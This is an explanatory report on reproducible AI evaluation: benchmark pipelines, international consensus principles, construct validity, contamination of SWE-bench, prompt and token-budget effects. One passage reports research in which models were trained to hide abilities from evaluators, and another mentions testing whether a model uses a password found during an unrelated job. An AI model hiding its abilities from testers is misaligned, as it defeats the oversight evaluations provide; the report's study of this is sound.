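# Principles for reproducible and transparent evaluation of AI systems

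## What an AI evaluation is and what the shared principles ask of it

An AI evaluation is a planned test of an AI model, or of a product built on one, that produces evidence on a stated question, such as whether one model repairs software better than another or whether a chatbot gives safe answers about medicines. Developers publish evaluation results when they release a model, governments use them to judge risks, and companies use them to decide what to buy. Many of these results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items (single questions or tasks) with a rule for scoring the answers. Since November 2024, a group of public institutes from nine countries and the European Union has worked on common methods for such tests, and in February 2026 it published a first list of principles that its members agree on.

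### From a question to a percentage

GPQA-Diamond is a benchmark of 198 hard science questions, each with four possible answers. For each question, the evaluator's software writes a prompt containing the question, the options labelled A to D, and a few lines of instruction, such as a request to reason step by step and finish with the chosen letter. The software sends the prompt to the model, meaning the trained network itself, along with settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is. A short program called the extractor searches the model's reply for a letter, and the software compares that letter with the answer key. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, so a model with 150 correct answers scores 75.8%, and that figure goes into the chart or the press release. A careful evaluator also keeps the transcripts, which are the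 full records of what the model received, wrote and did on each question.

Two teams can follow all these steps carefully and still publish different percentages. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, compared four public code libraries that include GPQA-Diamond. It found four different prompt templates and default temperatures from 0 to 1. When it tried different prompts and temperatures on the model gpt-oss, the effect was small. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about twelve questions, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much.

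The choice of hosting company mattered more. Many companies serve the same open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), and Epoch AI found that some cut replies short, set a lower length limit than they advertised, or rejected requests when busy. In this experiment, Epoch AI counted a request that kept failing as a wrong answer, so hosting faults lowered the model's score.

Much larger gaps can come from steps that look routine. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the model Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and changed one thing at a time. With replies limited to 8 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model scored 0.08%, because nearly every reply was cut off before it reached an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.18%. A careful team wouldn't choose a limit of 8, but it could easily inherit a limit of 256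 from a tool's default settings. At 256, the model scored 51.55%, and 59.2% of its replies were cut off.

Verma then scored one fixed set of replies with three rules for extracting the answer. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.37%. Accepting only a number that followed an agreed marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is", gave 54.59% because it sometimes picked up intermediate sums. The first two rules are both reasonable, yet the 2.5-point difference between them could reverse the order of two closely matched models.

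Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the whole procedure as a chain of functions:

$$S_b(m) = A_b(E_b(I_b(m, P_b(D_b))))$$

The formula reads from the inside out. For a benchmark *b*, the evaluator starts with a dataset *D*, turns its items into prompts (*P*), has the model *m* generate replies under certain settings (*I*), extracts and scores the answers (*E*), and combines the marks (*A*) into a single score, *S*. A change at any of these five stages can change *S* even if the model stays the same.

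Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and ten models and found 15 recurring faults. On one benchmark, the software ended each reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while it was still reasoning, so its replies came back empty. When the auditors let it finish and removed the reasoning before extracting the answer, its score rose by 85.9 points. Such cases are rare. Among the eight models whose scores changed with the extraction rule, the largest gap was 79.7 points but the median was only 1.3. A reader who has only the final percentage cannot tell whether a score is one of the few that the extraction rule changes greatly. Rankings also changed when the auditors standardised the procedure as far as each benchmark allowed, with nine of the ten models moving by at least three places on at least one benchmark. The auditors offer their standardised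 procedure as a diagnostic tool and do not claim that it is the only correct way to score.

An evaluation is repeatable if the same team gets the same result again with the same setup, and reproducible if a different team reaches a consistent result from the published description.

### What a test can be about

A construct is the ability or tendency that researchers want a test to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which the test measures it. Abilities and tendencies are different kinds of construct and are tested differently. For example, one test might measure whether an AI system can carry out a cyberattack, and another whether it tends to attempt one.

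A capability test measures how well a model performs a task. For example, the tester gives the model a program with a known flaw and checks whether the model finds it. In a safeguard test, or red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to get a product to write an attack that its developer wants it to refuse. A propensity test measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as using a password it finds during an unrelated job. A human uplift study compares how far people get with the model and with an ordinary resource such as internet search, using a separate group for each.

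Results from one kind of evaluation are poor evidence about what another kind measures. A model may do well on exam questions about hacking and still add little to what a novice could find online. A refusal counts as a failure in a capability test but a success in a safeguard test, so readers can learn little from a capability score unless they know whether the safeguards were on.

An evaluation can also test either a model or a system, which is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters and interface. People almost always use the system. In *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), Singapore AISI, the country's AI safety institute, uses invented facts to show how the same fault differs between the two. A general-purpose model may make a false claim about history. A customer-service chatbot may describe a refund policy that the company does not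 have, and a system with the power to act may pay out the wrong refund. A general knowledge benchmark would miss the last two. Singapore AISI therefore advises evaluators to access the system as its users do, with the same filters and tools, and to base test items on the work it actually does. For a product that writes medical notes, that means asking it to summarize consultations between clinicians and patients rather than answer multiple-choice questions. Such realistic tests make results from one deployment hard to compare with results from another.

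Even on a standard benchmark, a model's result can depend on its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, changing only the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

### How the Network began

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, governments released a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. The institutes that followed it up met in San Francisco that November and founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members were, and still are, the European Union, the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) lists four priorities: research on risks and capabilities, common testing practices, shared approaches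 to matters such as interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development.

The United States was the first chair of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the launch fact sheet from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a first joint testing exercise had already shown members how much small differences in method can affect results. The Network's *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) lists six qualities of a good risk assessment that the members agreed on, including "transparent" and "reproducible".

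In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the NeurIPS research conference, and renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the change as a closer focus on the science of measurement. The new name omits the word "safety", and the members' stated reasons for taking part now vary. British ministers describe trust as a condition for adopting AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) ties American participation to innovation, American values and countering authoritarian influence. Governments with such different aims can probably agree more easily on how to run a test than on which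 risks to accept.

### Eight areas of consensus and five open questions

The Network published its list on 13 February 2026. NIST describes the result as a "preliminary consensus", and the fullest account is UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute. The members agree that evaluators should:

1. specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test, and refer to that purpose in the report;
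2. communicate their methods, choices and reasons so that others can replicate the results and the analysis, and spell out the justification and the uncertainty behind any claim about effects in the real world;
3. fit the settings to the type of evaluation, which may call for performance in expected use or for the best the model can do. The second needs elicitation, the adjustment of prompts, tools and settings until the model shows the level of ability in question;
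4. check quality both when they design the test and when they have the results, for example by reading transcripts, even if resources are short;
5. describe each evaluation separately in the report, including the elicitation they carried out;
6. make the main findings clear to non-specialists, without leaving out the technical detail;
7. strengthen validity, with estimates of uncertainty and with test conditions, such as scaffolds and spending limits, that resemble real use;
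8. consider how a system performs in different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work differently from place to place.

The seventh area combines two separate problems. The first is statistical, since a score on a sample of questions only estimates how the model would do on similar questions. The second is external validity, the degree to which results hold outside the test. Adding more questions won't ensure external validity if the questions are unlike the real work.

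The second area is the most relevant to disagreements between careful teams. Two teams following it could still choose different extractors for GSM8K, but each would publish the one it used, so a reader who saw 87.87% in one report and 90.37% in another could find the cause. All eight areas are this general. They set no minimum number of transcripts to read and no limit on how uncertain a publishable score may be, so an evaluator could do very little and still claim to have followed most of them.

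The members also listed five questions they had not settled. Should an evaluation rest on a risk model, a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm in the world? What should evaluators put first when money, people and time are short? Which information should they share, and which should they withhold because it could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability? How flexible should templates for evaluation reports be? How should evaluators test whole systems? UK AISI records agreement that evaluators should test systems, but no settled practice for doing so.

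The question about risk models is surprising for a body whose founding documents were largely about risk. People at the San Diego meeting raised it, noting that many evaluations, such as runs of public benchmarks, do not measure risk.

Several members have since published their own answers. Singapore addressed the question about systems, and France's evaluation institute, INESIA, addressed the one about priorities. Canada's AI safety institute addressed disclosure in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, hosted by the country's industry department, ISED. *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends sharing as much as possible while withholding dangerous test material, details of successful attacks on safeguards, and enough test items to keep them out of later models' training data. It adds little to what the meeting concluded about templates, which is that they are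 useful and must stay flexible. These are the views of individual institutes, and the Network as a whole has not adopted them.

### The first best-practice document

The Network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first detailed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft American guide to the same kind of test. It is for third-party evaluators (organisations that test models they did not develop), especially those new to the work. It covers choosing an objective and a benchmark, then designing the procedure, elicitation and evaluation code, and finally running and debugging the test.

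The guidance covers only automated evaluations of language models, in which no person judges whether each answer is correct. Either a fixed rule scores the answers, as with GPQA-Diamond, or another language model does, known as an LLM judge. The guidance mostly concerns capability tests that others have already built. The Network calls a single set of tasks an "evaluation" and the whole exercise a "testing run", and notes that others call these a "benchmark" and an "evaluation".

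The Network left out a good deal on purpose:

- how to build a new test, and how to interpret the results of any test;
- red-teaming and other tests of safeguards;
- tests of agents, systems that use tools and take many steps on their own;
- propensity tests and human uplift studies;
- assessments of professional-level skill that need a domain expert to judge them;
- "open-world" evaluations, a new approach that sets models long tasks in real settings.

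The Network explains why its guidance leaves out agents. Much of the advice applies to them, but the agent's reliability, the design of its scaffold and the isolated environment in which it runs raise further problems, for which the guidance refers readers elsewhere. Starting with the simplest kind of test makes sense for a new evaluator, but the guidance falls some way short of the February consensus, in which the members agreed that evaluators should test systems as well as models.

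The exclusion of interpretation may matter more to the people who use the results. An evaluator can follow every step and obtain a sound figure, but the document gives a buyer or a minister no guidance on whether 76% is good enough for the purpose. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members will next work on further best practices, with particular attention to agents.

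## Stating the purpose and choosing a test that serves it

Whether a score of 76% is good enough depends on what someone intends to do with it, so planning an evaluation starts with the decision the result will inform and ends with the choice of a benchmark. The Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* has evaluators establish why they are testing, define the construct, consider how a test could measure it, and then survey the available benchmarks. NIST's draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, follows a similar order, with objectives and the choice of benchmarks making up the first of its three stages.

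### The order of work

Suppose that a public agency wants a chatbot to answer questions about the benefits it pays, and that it is considering two models. (The agency and its figures are invented.) Its plan could look like this:

1. **The decision.** The agency will use model A, model B or neither. "Neither" has to be a real option, or the test can only ever show which model is less bad.
2. **The construct.** "Good at benefits questions" is too vague to score. The agency settles on the share of the public's questions that the chatbot answers correctly under the current rules, and fully enough for the person to act on. If a question lacks a necessary fact, such as the claimant's age, the right response is to ask for it.
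3. **The exclusions.** The test does not cover appeals, complaints or decisions on claims. Writing this down makes it harder for someone to cite a good result later in support of a use that nobody tested.
4. **The result that would change the decision.** The agency will adopt a model only if it answers at least 90% of questions correctly and if at most 2% of its answers would cost a claimant money. If both models pass, the cheaper one wins. If neither does, staff go on answering the questions.
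5. **The test.** The agency now looks for a test that can produce those two percentages.

Meeting one of the two limits in the fourth step makes it harder to meet the other. A chatbot that referred everyone to a caseworker would never cost a claimant money, but it would answer almost no questions. The Network gives a similar example from hiring. The same model could suit an employer who wants to miss no strong candidates but not one who wants to let no weak candidates through.

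### Fixing the plan before the results arrive

Suppose model A answers 88% of the questions correctly. A manager who favours it points out that some questions were ambiguous, and that without them the score is 91%. The manager may be right about the questions, but probably nobody would have looked for ambiguous ones if the score had been 92%.

Preregistration guards against this by having researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect data. If the agency had filed a dated plan with a rule for ambiguous questions, anyone could check whether it followed that plan when it calculated the 91%.

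Clinical researchers registered their trials in advance long before psychologists adopted the practice in response to a crisis over unreliable findings. In a large 2015 replication project, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) recounts this history and argues that the risk of unreliable findings is greater in behavioural experiments on AI, because researchers can choose from many defensible settings and another run costs pennies. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. Some combinations showed strong anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models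 that agreed and presented their agreement as a robust finding.

Researchers using Vaccaro's template for a plan specify the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings and the rule for handling refused or garbled replies. They can adjust the plan if they state the conditions beforehand, for example that harder questions will replace the first set if a pilot run scores above 90%. The economist John Horton and colleagues saw little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to register, since expense no longer stops researchers from trying settings until one "works".

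A more serious difficulty is that a researcher can run everything first and then register the version that worked. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to disclose their pilot runs, but this relies on their honesty. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose running the registered plan on the first suitable model released after the registration date, which nobody could have tried in advance. They tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the true answer. In one, models had to spot AI-written peer reviews in a collection from 2020, before such tools were widely available. In about 73% of cases, a setup that produced a false finding on one model did not produce one on the next, so roughly a quarter of false findings recurred. In the part of the experiment that they had preregistered, six of seven such setups produced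 no false finding on the new model.

The agency has to choose between two existing models, so it can't wait for the next one. It can do something similar by holding back a random part of its questions, using the rest to settle the prompts and scoring rules, and then running the held-back questions once.

Researchers can still depart from a registered plan, but registration makes the changes visible. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful omissions in medical answers, includes a table of departures from its registered plan. The plan was to exclude empty replies, but those from GPT-5.2 were later scored as omissions. Under the original plan, the first hypothesis held for five of the six models and narrowly failed for GPT-5.2, so readers can see where the change matters.

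### Why a general knowledge score does not answer the agency's question

A general knowledge benchmark would be a poor way to compare the two models, although looking up their scores would be quickest. It might cover physics, law and history, but it won't contain this agency's income limits, which may change every year. If it is multiple-choice, a model only has to pick the right answer, whereas the chatbot has to write one. Its questions include all the facts needed to answer them, while members of the public often leave out the fact that matters. It also counts every error equally, so a wrong date for a battle lowers the score as much as a wrong deadline for a claim.

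A high score is still some evidence of general ability, and the agency could reasonably use it to draw up a shortlist. But it would be little help in predicting which of two strong models would meet the 90% and 2% limits.

A better test would draw several hundred past questions at random from a full year of the agency's own records, with personal details removed. Experienced caseworkers would write the reference answers and note the rule behind each. The agency would then test the whole chatbot, including its instructions and its access to the rulebook, and give the same questions to trained staff for comparison. Caseworkers would mark the answers and flag any that would cost someone money.

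This is slower than running a public benchmark, and the agency may be tempted to turn the questions into multiple-choice items that software can mark. The Network warns that automation can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can score easily. If the agency uses an LLM judge, the Network advises checking its marks against human marks on a representative sample.

### What makes a test valid

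Nobody can measure a model's skill at benefits questions, or any other capability, as directly as they can measure a person's height, so a score is only indirect evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes the comparison with height. Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for traits such as personality, and they look for several kinds of evidence that a test measures the intended trait.

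A test has face validity if it looks like a reasonable measure of the construct, and content validity if it covers all the important parts of the construct. A benefits test with no questions about disability payments would lack content validity even if its other questions were well written. A test has ecological validity if it resembles real conditions, and predictive validity if its scores forecast later performance. The agency could check predictive validity after launch by marking a sample of live answers.

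A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity if they agree less with those of tests of different constructs. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, ranked 53 models on each benchmark, and examined whether the rankings agreed more within groups than between them.

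Rankings on knowledge benchmarks matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks about as well as they matched rankings on other knowledge benchmarks, so the two labels may not refer to separate abilities. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often produced rankings that barely agreed or even ran in opposite directions. When Desai and colleagues sorted the benchmarks into three scoring formats, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

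One of their cases involves BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. A typical item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings from reasoning benchmarks than with those from other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in a commercial model release, so a buyer who relies on it may mostly be learning how well the model reasons.

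These correlations justify a closer look but do not prove that a benchmark is invalid. Weak agreement between two bias tests may mean that bias has several distinct parts. Desai and colleagues also did not control for general ability, which may raise a model's scores on many tests at once and make different capabilities look alike.

A test can lose validity at any point between a broad concept and a final score. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities, Risks, and Impacts*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues describe three steps in which evaluators turn the concept into a precise definition, turn the definition into scoring instructions, and apply the instructions to particular cases. They ask for the same care with the context of use and the metric. The agency could define a correct answer perfectly and still get the context wrong, for example by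 drawing all its questions from January, when people mostly ask about new payment rates.

### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often people who build benchmarks take this care. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189. They screened these with GPT-4o mini, after checking it against human labels on 50 papers, which left 522. Experts then read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

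The 29 reviewers answered 21 questions about each paper, covering what it set out to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. The main findings were:

- 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
- 61.2% dealt with a construct made up of several abilities, which a single score can hide.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 12.3% took their items only from data that was easy to obtain.
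- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. The percentages are approximate, because many of the questions called for judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of those that buyers see most often.

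Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations, each with a checklist. The Network's guidance repeats several of the checklist items almost word for word. The table applies all eight to the agency's test.

| Recommendation | In the benefits test |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | The agency writes down what counts as a correct and complete answer. |
| Measure only that phenomenon | A correct answer in an unexpected layout still counts. |
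| Build a representative dataset | Staff draw questions at random from a full year of records. |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | If questions come from an old staff exam, the agency reports this and checks them against current rules. |
| Prepare for contamination | The questions stay off the public web, and some stay in reserve. |
| Compare models statistically | Each score comes with an estimate of its uncertainty. |
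| Analyse the errors | Caseworkers sort wrong answers by cause, such as an outdated rate or a misread question. |
| Justify the validity | The agency explains why success on past questions should carry over to new ones. |

A benchmark's validity depends on the claim it is used to support. As a worked example, Bean and colleagues assessed GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They judged it generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, but were less satisfied with its scores as evidence of general logical reasoning, since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

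### Checking a benchmark that already exists

Most evaluators will use a benchmark that someone else built, and its difficulty is the easiest thing to check. If nearly every model fails or nearly every model succeeds, the scores can't distinguish between them. A benchmark is called saturated when the best models all score near the maximum. Desai and colleagues compared the best model with the median one on each of their 56 benchmarks and dropped four because the gap was too small.

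The number of items affects how uncertain the score is, and their variety affects how far it generalises. Five hundred questions built on one template may all share the same quirk. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers. A human baseline shows whether a score is high or low for the task. If trained staff answer only 85% of the agency's questions correctly, a 90% requirement asks for more than staff achieve, but if they answer 99% correctly, it allows ten times their error rate.

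Wrong answer keys and contamination are harder to find. Both affected SWE-bench Verified, which was for a time the standard test of software repair. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the code and a description of the problem, and its repair must pass tests that it can't see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 after experts had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older version, with three experts reviewing each task.

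In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, one task required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so many correct repairs failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

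The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI selected because o3 struggled with them. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, which is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If no correct solution could pass those 82 tasks, an honest model could score at most about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

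OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. Each model reproduced the original repair or details of the task text for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure in training, though it did not estimate how many points that exposure added.

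OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken too. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of that 80.3% must come from them. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass. An evaluator who inspects only the items that models fail, as OpenAI did in February, will tend to miss such faults.

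### Private test items

Keeping test items private reduces the chance that a model has trained on them. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately, and NIST is starting a programme that runs models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Keeping test items secret, however, stops outsiders from looking for faulty items or repeating the evaluation, so they have to trust whoever holds the questions. Engineers could trace the `get_annotation` fault because the task and its tests were public. Private items also take more work, since someone has to write them from scratch and replace any that leak. Bean and colleagues recommend holding back part of the set, which lets outsiders inspect the rest. A model that does much better on the public items than on equally hard private ones has probably seen the public ones.

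The agency could publish fifty questions with their reference answers, keep the others, and let an outside auditor read the full set.

### Does every evaluation need a risk model?

A risk model is an account of how harm could come about. In the agency's case, the chatbot might give the wrong deadline, a claimant trusts it and applies late, the agency rejects the claim, and the claimant can't pay the rent. Each step suggests something to test, such as how often the chatbot gets deadlines wrong and whether it directs people to the official page. The 2% limit on costly answers comes from this kind of reasoning, without which the plan might have counted every error equally.

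The Network's members have left open whether every evaluation should have a risk model. UK AISI writes that, at their best, risk models tie evaluations to concrete scenarios instead of abstract capabilities. They also let critics dispute the reasoning. For example, someone who knows the benefits system might point out that claimants rarely rely on the chatbot for deadlines but often ask it whether it's worth applying.

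However, a research group comparing two models on algebra would have to invent a danger to satisfy such a rule. A risk model can also narrow a test too much. If the agency looks only for missed deadlines, it may not notice that the chatbot discourages eligible people from applying.

The Network's July guidance requires a stated purpose for every evaluation. It mentions threat models, a similar idea, as one of several sources of evidence when a benchmark relates only indirectly to the evaluator's objective. This division seems sensible, because a comparison of algebra skills needs a purpose and a construct, but a decision about whether a system is safe enough to use also needs an account of what could go wrong. Without that account, nobody can explain why the limit is 2% rather than 10%.

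## Choosing prompts, settings and effort

Once the benefits agency has its questions, it must write the instructions for the two models, choose which tools to allow, and set how long a model may work on an answer and how many tries it gets. Adjusting these choices is called elicitation. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training computing power would have.

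### Prompts, tools and reasoning effort

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks with five prompting methods, from a plain instruction to prompts optimised by software. It scored every reply with the same code. The average score was 60.5% with the plain instruction and 66.2% when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The optimised prompts gave almost no further improvement.

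The gains were uneven enough to change some rankings. On a benchmark of medical calculations, o3 Mini beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34.0% to 21.0% with the plain instruction, but Claude led slightly, 35.3% to 34.7%, when each model used its best prompt. o3 Mini was the only one of the six models that reasoned before answering even when the prompt didn't ask it to, which probably explains why it gained so little. Leading models now generally do this, so the wording of a prompt tends to matter less on simple tests, as Epoch AI found with gpt-oss.

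The choice of prompt can still change the order of models with similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, is close to the agency's own case. Switching between its three prompts typically moved a model's score by 0.034, while the gap between the best and worst of its 15 models was 0.242. The strong and weak groups stayed the same, but models in the middle often changed places.

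For agents, the choice of scaffold also affects scores and token use. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired the software benchmark that OpenAI had stopped recommending and ran three open-weight models on its 642 tasks with three scaffolds each. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. For some models, token use varied more than scores. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found up to 40-fold differences in tokens per solved task, while pass rates differed by at most 8 points.

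Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. Higher effort generally raises both the score and the cost. Developers choose their own labels for the levels, so "high" on one model may mean much more work than "high" on another. The number of tokens used or the money spent is a better measure for comparing effort across models.

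### What larger budgets reveal

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, tested how far scores rise when models have much larger token budgets. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same scaffold and up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer it submitted was right, and in the other five it received only confirmation that the answer was saved. A model could keep submitting answers until it ran out of tokens or began repeating itself. The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget from its usual level to the experiment's limit.

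| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Limit in the experiment | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
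| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks and varied widely between models. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, perhaps because a model can't check its medical advice the way it can check a program by running it.

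Token budgets made a large difference in cybersecurity evaluations. In March 2026, UK AISI and the security company Irregular published results from private cyber tasks on which models could work for far longer than usual. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes attempts of up to 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only with budgets above 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. An attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, but a full evaluation costs more because it needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

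The token budget also affects estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. AISI estimated that the best models had a cyber time horizon, at an 80% success rate, of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A government that saw only the low-budget results would underestimate both the models' ability and how fast it was growing.

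Evaluators can look for a sensible budget limit by plotting the score against the budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound. Irregular also suggests calculating the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost falls at first as larger budgets produce more successes, then rises once most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong.

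### Best achievable performance or performance in expected use

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help with a serious cyberattack should look for the best achievable performance. Attackers can try many prompts and pay for long runs, so a low score from a test with little elicitation would be falsely reassuring. That performance also depends on who is using the model, so UK AISI considers the skills, knowledge and computing resources of different kinds of attacker.

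The agency needs to know how well its chatbot will perform in expected use. The chatbot will run with one prompt, at an effort setting the agency can afford, and each claimant will see one answer. A score based on the best of ten answers at maximum effort would describe a service the agency won't offer. The agency still needs to do some elicitation, because it would fix a confusing prompt before launch and so should fix it before the test.

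Evaluators who track progress over time may care more about keeping the conditions the same. For one series of cyber time horizons, UK AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold, although it acknowledges that both understate what models can do. Without the limit, models succeed so often on its tasks that the institute can't calculate a time horizon.

Evaluators can miss an ability even when they search hard for a model's best performance. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to hide abilities and then tried to recover them. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task only fine-tuning, a further round of training, revealed the hidden ability. A low score after careful prompting is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, because the evaluator may just not have found the right method.

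### The same scoring, but sometimes different prompts

The Network asks evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. If the agency's caseworkers marked model A leniently and model B strictly, nobody could tell whether a gap between the scores came from the models or the marking.

The guidance is more flexible about prompts and settings, which affect the answers themselves. The agency will write its final prompt for whichever model it buys, so it should compare the models using a prompt that suits each one. If it had already fixed its prompt and wanted to know which model worked better with it, it should give both models that prompt.

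*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) compared how five models ranked when they all used the same prompt and when each used a prompt optimised for it. The test covered eight datasets, some of them from the business software company SAP. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical, 0 means unrelated and −1 means reversed. On GSM8K, one model ranked first with the shared prompt and a different one ranked first with optimised prompts.

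These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a buyer today, because the models date from 2024 and none was a reasoning model. With only five models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers the measure from 1 to 0.8. The researchers also tuned each prompt only once, so some of the changes in ranking may be due to chance.

### Elicitation step by step

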